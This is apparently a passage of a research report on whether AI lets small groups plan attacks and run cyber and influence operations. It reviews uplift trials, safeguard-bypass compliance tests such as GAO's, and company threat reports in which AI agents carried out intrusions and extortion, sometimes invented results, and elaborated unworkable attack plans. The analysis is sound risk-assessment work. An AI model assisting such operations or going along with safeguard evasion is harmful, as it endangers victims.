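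Coordinating a team also requires information about what its members are doing. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) describes *Team Agent*, an experimental assistant that handles background coordination by joining a team's chats, shared documents and code repositories through its own account. Offices already produce this material in their ordinary work. A covert group that avoids writing things down would give such an agent little information, and a group that started keeping records for the agent to use would face Shapiro's dilemma again.

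The experiments are least informative about commitment. Procter & Gamble employees reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety working with AI than working alone, so AI may supply some of the encouragement that colleagues provide. But they were spending a day on product ideas, with a chance to impress their managers. In Ju and Aral's human pairs, people who exchanged more friendly and personal messages also produced more, whereas friendly conversation with the AI agent was associated with lower-quality ads. Members of a covert group may need small talk to decide whether they trust one another enough to go ahead, even if a firm may be glad to save the time.

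## Tests of AI help with planning and acquiring

Researchers and AI companies have tested whether AI helps with planning attacks, mostly biological ones. In some tests, people playing attackers write a plan and experts judge whether it could work. In others, testers ask an AI model for help with an attack and record whether it refuses. None of the tests goes beyond writing or harmless laboratory work.

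### How an uplift trial works

An *uplift trial* compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not. To test a model on conference planning, for example, researchers might recruit forty people and randomly choose twenty to get the model. All forty would have the same brief, the same deadline and ordinary internet access. Experts would then score the plans without knowing who had used the model.

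Each precaution rules out another explanation for the result. If people could choose whether to use the model, skilled planners might choose it more often, and their plans would have been better anyway. Drawing lots spreads skill evenly only when the groups are large, because one gifted planner can decide the result in a group of three. The control group, who work without the model, shows what people can achieve with a search engine and some patience. Blind grading prevents experts who expect AI to help from favouring its users. Careful researchers also announce their main measure in advance, so they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards.

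Researchers can report the gain from using a model as a difference or as a ratio. If people with the model average 60 points out of 100 and people without it average 30, the difference is 30 points and the ratio is 2. If the model adds the same 30 points for people who would have scored 10, they score 40 and the ratio is 4. A large ratio may therefore mainly reflect a control group that did badly. Neither figure measures how likely a plan is to succeed, since a plan that scores 60 points can still be certain to fail because of one missing step.

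The result also depends on what the researchers compare. Search engines now show AI answers above their links, so a trial that blocks those answers measures the gain over an internet that fewer and fewer people use. If the researchers remove the model's safeguards, they learn what the model can do, which may be much more than a customer could get from it with the safeguards on.

Such trials are slow and expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) checked seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported one.

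### RAND's red-team study

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an early trial in which people wrote attack plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested two models from the summer of 2023 with their safeguards in place. Twelve teams of three researchers had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios, and each researcher could spend up to 80 hours on it. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had model A and one also had model B.

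Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave one score for biological feasibility and another for operational feasibility, meaning how practical the rest of the plan was. The overall score, called viability, is the square root of the product of the two, which penalises lopsided plans. Scores of 3 and 3 give 3, while scores of 5 and 1 give only 2.2.

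| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower overall than teams without one (p = 0.64, so the gap could easily be chance). The experts rated no plan as satisfactory. The models are more than three years old, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but its separate operational score is still the closest thing to a public measurement of how much AI helps with organising.

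The teams with model A had higher operational scores than the internet-only teams in three scenarios and equal scores in the fourth, while their biology scores were slightly lower on average. This pattern would fit AI helping more with organising than with technical work, but the operational gain of 0.88 points was also not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and Mouton and colleagues point out that testing two models on two scores gave four chances of a lucky result. The teams also complained that model A refused many questions, including operational ones, and the chat logs did not show that it caused the better scores.

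In one scenario, good organisation did not make up for a technical mistake. The team with model A scored 4.50 on operations and 1.25 on biology, for an overall 2.37. The team with only the internet scored 3.00 and 4.25, for an overall 3.57. The first team got the biology wrong, then put its effort into an operational plan that depended on the mistake.

It is unclear how much of the operational score reflects organising ability. RAND added two teams whose members had operational experience but little background in biology or AI, and neither scored higher on operations than the internet-only team in the same scenario. Another team, whose members were experts in using AI models but had no operational background, got the highest operational score, though it had a lighter review. That team drew the central parts of its plan from reading, not from the model. Either practical experience hardly shows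 in a written plan, or individual teams differed so much that the comparison is mostly noise. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

The study was also too small to find a modest effect. It could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed roughly ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22 points. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that this study and a similar one were inconclusive but should guide the design of later research.

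### Anthropic's trials

A year later the results looked different. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial of both models. A system card is a company's published account of what a model can do and how risky it is. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

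The control group averaged 25 percent of the available points, plus or minus 13. People with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, plus or minus 13, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, plus or minus 11. Dividing these averages by the control group's gives an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. An earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, had reached 1.53.

These ratios are less precise than figures with two decimal places appear. If the true score for Opus 4 users were at the bottom of its range and the control group's at the top, the ratio would be 1.3. In the opposite case, it would be 6.3. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how much the ratio depends on a few participants. Because the control group scored 25 percent, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, below the fivefold uplift that Anthropic named as a sign of significant additional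 risk.

The trial scored written plans, so its figure of 2.53 does not measure a change in the chance of success, although it resembles Amodei's remark about doubling or tripling that chance. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error, so the plans in all the groups may have had almost no chance of working as written. Anthropic calls written trials much weaker than real-world evidence because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

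The system card describes the task as planning how to make a weapon, which mostly takes technical knowledge, although the word *acquisition* in the trial's name suggests procurement. Participants could have gained the same number of points by using Claude to put the steps in a sensible order or to understand the biology, and a single total doesn't show which kind of help raised the score.

Later trials tested more technical work. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would stop the procedure from working.

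| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt still had two critical failures. A procedure with four fatal mistakes instead of six still doesn't work, though it leaves fewer for somebody else to find and fix. The biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5. This may be partly because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with groups of ten, the rest of the difference could be chance.

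The last row of the table is relevant to group size. The agent wrote protocols about as good as those of trained biologists using the same model, so the biologist seems to have added little on this task, much like the second person at Procter & Gamble. But this result comes from only five runs, and the agent just had to write a document. It did not have to order anything or notice that a supplier was late.

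In another trial, ten biologists with Mythos Preview wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic reports no control group, so the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed. They rated no plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning the premise. If newer models do the same, a small group that replaces colleagues with AI could end up with a more polished version of a bad plan, because it would lack competent members who might have objected, which is one way larger groups catch mistakes.

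Specialists got more out of the model than these participants did. Experts Anthropic asked to probe it could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and they valued how quickly it drew together research from several fields. This is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps the unskilled, although several of the experts thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field.

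Anthropic has since become more worried. It concluded in its June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and said the decision about the model's risk level was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with only basic technical training. It urges the company to run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

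### From a written plan to laboratory work

A better plan is useful only if someone can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, in the largest public trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together stand in for the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

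The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone completed them (6.6 percent), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

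So few people succeeded that the main measure provides little evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 percent. Both groups had underestimated how hard the work was for beginners.

People with AI did slightly better on measures of partial progress. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight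 than one they had committed to in advance.

Opus 4, which belongs to the same generation of models, multiplied the points for a written plan by about 2.5, whereas AI in the laboratory multiplied success by perhaps 1.4. The participants, tasks and scoring were all different, so the gap cannot show exactly how much of a plan's improvement disappears in practice, but it does suggest that plan scores overstate practical help. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because a video shows how to do something that text can only describe. This supports the objection about tacit skill.

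How participants ordered supplies is more relevant to logistics. They had to choose what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. Those with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it, but requested the right materials no more often. The models often gave wrong answers about what one of the tasks required. In this small respect, then, AI helped with organising but not with the technical knowledge needed to order correctly.

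The trial provides little other evidence about organising, because the researchers had already done most of it. They found and equipped the laboratory and bought the supplies. Participants worked independently, and the researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help, so they had nobody to coordinate. The trial also predates agents that could have done much of the searching and record-keeping unprompted. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

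### What models will answer

A *compliance test* measures whether an AI model helps when asked. Testers write requests that a plotter might make, send them to the model and score the replies. These tests are much cheaper than uplift trials and can cover many models.

The best-known recent example comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress. Its November 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from the previous spring. Each platform produced a feasible attack plan in less than twelve hours. In every case, safeguards refused requests, removed text or suspended an account, but the testers got past them. GAO checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and expert interviews.

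According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators assigned each platform at random to one of two scenarios and ran each test once. All four tests produced plans, which shows that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. If each platform's safeguards failed only half the time, all four tests would still produce plans about 6 percent of the time. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests.

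GAO says the information was not new, but AI could assemble it within hours instead of weeks or months. This may be the most important finding for a group short of people, since gathering and ordering scattered information takes labour. But GAO had no team do the same job without AI, and the size of the gain depends on how long that team would have taken. If one person would need 40 hours without AI, finishing in twelve amounts to an effective size of about three, and if one person would need three months, or roughly 500 hours, it amounts to about forty. Either figure would apply only to the planning, because nobody carried out any part of these plans.

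GAO called the plans in its test "feasible", whereas RAND's experts had rated none of the plans in theirs satisfactory. Models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2026, but the tasks also differed. RAND asked for large-scale biological attacks, while GAO chose simpler, conventional ones that take much less technical knowledge to carry out. The two results are therefore consistent with the argument that help with organising matters most where the technique is easy, but they do not confirm it, because GAO judged each plan as a whole.

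Some surveys have covered many more models. *Yapay zekâ modellerine terör güvenliği testi* (Demirel, 2026), an article for the Turkish news site Manşet Haber, describes a test in which 27 models gave usable information in reply to about a third of terrorism-related requests. In October, the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published results from testing more than 130 models with hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

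A model fails Tech Against Terrorism's test if it scores below 90 out of 100, or if it gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is sensible for a safety test because one such answer may be enough to do damage. But a model that gave one such answer and refused every other request would fail, as would a model that refused nothing, so the share of models that failed does not measure how much help a typical plotter would get.

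The results also depend on which models were tested. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a report based on the CBS story, links the failures to models altered to remove their safeguards. One open-weight model scored 97 before the alteration and about 3 afterwards. The headline figure therefore partly measures how fragile the safeguards on open-weight models are, and it is less informative about the products that most people use.

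Compliance tests lack a control group, so they cannot distinguish a useful answer from one that a plotter could have found in ten minutes without AI. They can also miss help that looks innocent. No sensible test would fail a model for comparing van hire prices or drawing up a rota, because millions of people ask for such help. The content filters that missed romance scams had the same problem with friendly conversation. A model could refuse every openly violent request and still do a group's ordinary paperwork, so even a perfect score would leave much unknown about how far AI helps such groups organise.

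### The missing measurement

No public test appears to have measured help with coordination or logistics separately from help with technical knowledge. RAND scored operations separately, but its teams were all the same size and did not have to obtain anything. Anthropic's trials produced a single score or a count of technical errors. Hong's participants worked without colleagues or suppliers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without scientific training and 47 with it, but gave them only questions and computing tasks, nearly all in biology.

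Kempkey and colleagues have little confidence in their forecast about coordination, but they are moderately confident that AI help with planning will raise both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. They cite documented plots as evidence. Part of that difference in confidence may be justified, but part may exist because researchers have tested planning and have hardly tested coordination.

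A suitable test would not need a violent scenario. Teams could stage a lawful public event that requires many suppliers, several sites and some specialised equipment. Researchers would vary two kinds of help independently:

| | No organising agent | Organising agent |
|---|---|---|
| **No expert instructions** | Teams work out both the technique and the arrangements | Teams get help with the arrangements only |
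| **Full expert instructions** | Teams get help with the technique only | Teams get help with both |

The bottom row is the most important because every team in it already knows what equipment to use and how to set it up, so any advantage for the teams with an agent must come from help with organising. The top row would show whether an agent is still useful to people who don't know what they need. The agent would have to decline technical questions, or the test would again mix technical help with help organising.

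The researchers would also need to test teams without AI, perhaps of three, six and twelve people. If three people with an agent performed as well as six without one, their effective size would be six. This direct comparison would be more reliable than the estimate from Ju and Aral's pairs.

The teams would have to hold the event, since most logistical failures may not show up in a written plan. Useful measures would include the hours people worked, the share of orders that arrived correct and on time, and how often someone had to correct the agent. The researchers could cancel one supplier in every team's project without warning to see how well the team recovered. They could also count how many outsiders dealt with each team, because an agent that saves labour by contacting fifty more suppliers could also make it harder for a group to stay hidden.

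Cost is probably one reason why nobody has published such a test. If 40 percent of teams without an agent finished on time and 60 percent of teams with one did, researchers would need about 95 teams of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three people per team, that is 570 participants, not counting the larger teams added for comparison. Testing whether the agent helps more when a team also has expert instructions would take about four times as many teams, if that extra benefit were also 20 percentage points.

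A cheaper first step would be for Anthropic and RAND to regrade the plans they already hold and publish only the new scores. Mouton and colleagues suggested dividing their two scores into narrower ones, and graders could mark scheduling, supply and division of labour separately from scientific accuracy.

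## Cyber and influence operations that AI companies have reported

Companies that sell AI models can see what attackers ask them to do, including the organising work that uplift trials have barely measured. Since 2025, several have described people who used AI to break into computers or spread propaganda. Almost all the work in such operations happens on a computer, so Amdahl's law predicts that they will gain the most from AI.

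### From one extortionist to teams of agents

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort its owners. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal set the aim and supplied a file of preferred methods. Claude carried out much of the intrusion, sorted the stolen data, used the victims' finances to judge how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

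In another case from August 2025, North Korean workers had obtained remote jobs at technology companies and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. The scheme still needed people to hold the jobs, but with AI they no longer needed years of training.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation in which AI agents did most of the work. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude, working as a team of agents, divided each intrusion into tasks, carried them out and kept records so that the work could resume days later or pass to another operator. People chose the targets, approved the move from studying a target to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and made the final decision about what to take.

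Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group mostly used standard, freely available security tools, and the main thing it built was software to connect them. Its advantage therefore came more from coordination than from new technical knowledge. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so someone had to check its findings.

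A small group can copy the methods of a state's hackers. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a campaign by one Russian-speaking criminal or a very small group. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, using at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and generate commands. The campaign succeeded against owners who had neglected basic security and largely failed at anything harder. When a plan didn't fit what the attacker found, the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

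By September 2026, Anthropic had found the Chinese group's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report adds that anyone can now download much of the software needed to coordinate the agents.

### A hacktivist and a group of extortionists

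The clearest case of a small group in that report is a lone hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause. In spring 2026 this French speaker targeted European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic found that the hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. AI agents studied the targets, reviewed code and vetted findings from several models. The stolen data included party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

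The hacktivist also used AI to build a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of rows of data, including data from earlier breaches. Anyone who found the site could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Building it took technical skill and a great deal of sorting and matching, clerical work that a small group would once have had to divide among its members or leave undone.

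Getting into a third of the targets is a much higher success rate than the Chinese group's handful out of 30. The difference may have little to do with AI, because a think tank is probably easier to break into than a major technology company or a government agency.

The extortionists were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They used their own tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic concluded that they were part of the same operation. One used ten rented servers to run an automated search for login credentials, which provided access in most of the breaches linked to that person. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate also collected access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

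The affiliates often gave the agents only a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and did not themselves understand the victim's systems. They handled the business side. They put stolen data on a public website to force a victim to pay, sold payment card records, and in one case claimed rewards for reporting flaws to companies they were also extorting. The separate crews shared a method and a market but apparently no staff, much like the customers of the criminal services described earlier.

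### The work people kept

Anthropic found that in most of the cyber operations in its September report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people kept control of choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents had done. The company calls these the decisions that matter most to the attackers, which suggests that the attackers kept control of them partly by choice. This division could shift, as Claude had already helped decide how much to demand from each victim in the August 2025 case.

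Review is the most likely of these to become a bottleneck. An attacker with thirty agents still has to find out which of the agents' discoveries are real, and each false one wastes time. The hacktivist had agents do some of that checking too, which helps only if they do not share the weaknesses of the agents they check.

More autonomy did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reports, a person directed every step. Autonomy lets attackers work faster and with less effort, but the damage depends on other things, such as what the victim has to lose. Anthropic expects the reduced effort to make more victims worth attacking. If so, the number of attacks would rise, while the average harm of a successful one might fall.

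### How many people it would have taken

Both Anthropic and Amazon compare these attackers with larger groups that did not have AI. None of the comparisons includes a number of people.

| Operation | Known attackers | Supposedly needed before | Who made the comparison | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations | One | "an entire cybercriminal team" | Anthropic | None |
| Chinese state-linked espionage | Not stated | "entire teams of experienced hackers" | Anthropic | None for the number of people |
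| Break-ins to 600 devices | One or a very small group | A "significantly larger and more skilled team" | AWS | Amount and variety of custom software |
| Hacktivist | One | "teams of operators" | Anthropic | None |
| Extortion affiliates | Several, not counted | "teams of operators" | Anthropic | None |

Amazon had the best evidence because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. It judged that so much custom software would normally have come from a well-resourced development team. But the amount of code is a poor measure of labour when AI writes it, because a human team might have written much less or used existing tools. Amazon found needless comments and elaborate formatting in the code, and programs that broke in unusual conditions.

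Anthropic estimated that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort in the Chinese campaign, based on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. If people would have had to do all the rest without AI, the group would have needed roughly five to ten times as much human labour.

Counting time instead gives a very different answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People supplied only about 3 to 5 percent of the total time, which would suggest a multiple of roughly twenty to thirty.

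Both figures are probably too high. An agent may make thousands of requests where an experienced person would make a few well-chosen ones, so measuring its activity overstates the labour it replaced. Anthropic also could not see work that people did without Claude, such as building the framework or using the stolen information. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams, whose labour is not in the estimate.

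In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. It looks at speed (how quickly an attacker works), scale (how many victims the attacker can handle) and depth (presumably how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems). Anthropic reports AI-assisted breaches completed in two to three hours and individuals using AI to handle dozens of victims at once. These figures don't show what the same attackers could have done without AI.

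The hacktivist's effective size depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how long the same work would have taken without AI. The campaign ran for about a month, or roughly 160 working hours. If a capable person without AI would have needed 40 hours for each of the 14 successful break-ins, or 560 hours in all, the hacktivist's effective size would be 3.5. If each break-in would have taken 160 hours, it would be 14. The 40 and 160 hours are invented, and both calculations leave out the failed attempts and the search engine, but either result would fit Anthropic's phrase "teams of operators".

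The number of targets reached can also overstate how much labour AI saved. The 200 organisations whose data one extortionist took all used the same software provider, so a single break-in exposed them all. Criminals used automated scanning to find weak systems before AI, so a person without AI could probably have reached some of the 600 devices too. AWS rated the attack on those devices as broad in scale but shallow in depth, which is a reason to report scale and depth separately.

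Only one of Anthropic's comparisons describes the same organisation before and after it started using AI. The organisation is a Chinese state unit that gathers intelligence on religious communities. Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. But Anthropic's more detailed account of the case mentions only one operator who did the work of a team, and doesn't explain how the company knew the unit's earlier size. If Anthropic could document the change, this case would be much better evidence than the other comparisons.

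### Whether skill still reveals the attacker

Anthropic writes that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation," although investigators have long treated it as a sign that a state was responsible. Its evidence is that the hacktivist, the extortionists and a Russian espionage operator all used agents in similar ways to attack many victims. Anthropic thinks attackers now differ mainly in what they want.

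Other findings support part of this claim. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that criminals planning a mass attack had a way to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google is highly confident that an AI model, probably not its own, helped them find and exploit the flaw. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible impact. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8 percent of its variation.

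That correlation is limited evidence because the score measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack succeeded. The sample also contains only accounts that the company caught and could describe in detail. If unskilled users were included mainly when they had done something alarming, the correlation would be weaker in the sample than among attackers in general.

The attacker AWS reported had professional-looking plans but could not repair failed attempts or improvise, and AWS used those failures to rate the person's skill as low to medium. An investigator who saw only the finished software, and not the whole operation, might misjudge the attacker's skill. Newer agents may recover from failure better, which would make failed attempts a less useful clue.

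Anthropic's investigators still linked the Russian operator to the state, partly through language, methods and choice of targets. Some of the small attackers were skilled. One Chinese-speaking espionage team in the September report targeted about fifty organisations and ran research into software flaws around the clock. Two of its members were computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

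News coverage can make the groups look smaller than they were. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that "two Chinese undergraduates" ran the research into software flaws. Anthropic describes a team of several operators, two of whom it identified as undergraduates, and does not give the team's full size.

### Stolen access to AI

Running many agents can cost more than a small group can afford. The hacktivist avoided this cost by running the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, codes that let software use a paid service and bill the key's owner. The extortionists also stole keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

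Anthropic says a thief can sell a stolen key or use it for an attack that someone else pays for and that appears to come from the key's owner. Criminals now steal keys to sell through brokers and unauthorised resellers. Google describes a related trade in anonymous access to premium models, supported by automated account registration and the abuse of free trials.

Attackers have also targeted AI companies' suppliers. One Russian-speaking criminal group stole keys from an AI supplier, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group tried to access an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic, but every attempt failed. Anthropic says the attackers took keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems.

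Buyers in this market risk being cheated, as they do in other criminal markets. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave customers a different model and stole their login details to sell to other resellers. A small group that relies on stolen access may also lose it during an operation if the owner notices the bill. Even so, because stolen access is available, the price of AI limits small groups less than it limits lawful firms.

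### Influence operations and their audiences

An influence operation is an attempt to change what people believe while hiding who is responsible. Anthropic describes nine in its September report, including one that used AI to manage staff. A Russian-speaking actor in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, ran daily propaganda through a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created. The actor supplied the topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts.

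Claude also drafted job descriptions, a scoring system for articles, a procedure for dismissing staff after three strikes, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The actor used Claude to score employees' work and recommend whom to keep. AI did a manager's work, but Shapiro's dilemma remained, because the station still employed people and supervising them through Claude left a record with an American company.

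Anthropic writes that this kind of administrative work "would otherwise need a staffed program office". It doesn't say how many staff, and it applies the phrase to several operations, some of which also produced manuals and databases of targets. A part-time administrator might have been enough to write one radio station's contracts and appraisals. Because the station had Russian state backing, this case shows more about what AI can do for a manager than about what a small independent group could achieve.

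In the other operation, AI replaced much more human writing. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which seems to have sold political influence to clients. Claude wrote articles for the sites and rewrote real journalists' stories with different political slants. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about twenty languages, under the names of invented journalists. It also had 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others to post comments.

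Anthropic does not say how many people this would have taken without AI. If a person needed an hour per article, writing the 8,913 articles alone would have taken about four and a half years of full-time work. Nine people could have done that in six months, though they might not have covered twenty languages between them. The agency's effective size for writing was probably large, even though the hour per article is a guess.

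Most of the articles got little visible attention. Anthropic rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six, for the widest public effect. Four operations in its report show that output and reach could differ greatly.

| Operation | Who ran it | What Claude helped produce | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
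| Central African radio | A Russian-speaking actor, with station staff | Scripts, posts, contracts and appraisals | Four |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person using 29 Claude accounts | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Fake news sites | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles | Two |
| Kenyan political posts | One person | Batches of 50 posts | One |

The radio station already had listeners, while the fake news sites had to find readers. The scale measures how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it. Anthropic also stopped several operations early, and some might have found an audience if they had run longer.

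OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Russian-linked user who generated seven short posts with one prompt. Six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The wording varied, so this was not a controlled experiment, but an existing audience seems to have mattered far more than the use of AI.

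The same document describes a Chinese campaign against dissidents and foreign critics that used AI but still employed at least hundreds of people. One part of it targeted a Japanese politician who is now the prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan that operation, which apparently went ahead anyway. OpenAI found little sign that the campaign reached an audience. Some videos had single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed campaign image it could find on one art-sharing site had 108 views.

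A later Russian operation reached more people, and employees seem to have done much of its work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. They controlled a supposed research centre whose Latin American staff apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves.

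Google reported in May 2026 that propagandists had used Gemini for research, writing and translation, but that none of these attempts had produced "breakthrough capabilities". A small group can now write enough for many publications, but finding readers still depends on reputation, money or control of a popular outlet.

### The limits of company reports

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are somewhat closer to ordinary misuse, though they are also a selected group. Of these accounts, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools or other capabilities for an attack. Only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is closer to running an attack.

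The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because they also found more unskilled and moderately skilled people using AI during live attacks.

A company also sees only activity on its own service. It can miss an attacker who uses an open-weight model, and it may see only part of an operation that uses several models. The Chinese campaign also ran other models on its own computers, which OpenAI learned only because a user asked ChatGPT to edit reports about the campaign. Attackers who hide well may never appear in any company's records, so the published cases could understate what the most capable groups can do and overstate how much a typical attacker achieves.

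Some figures come from the attackers. OpenAI read messages in which Cambodian scammers appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets and making thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify these figures. The operators of the Russian research centre were writing to a superior, so they had a reason to exaggerate their success.

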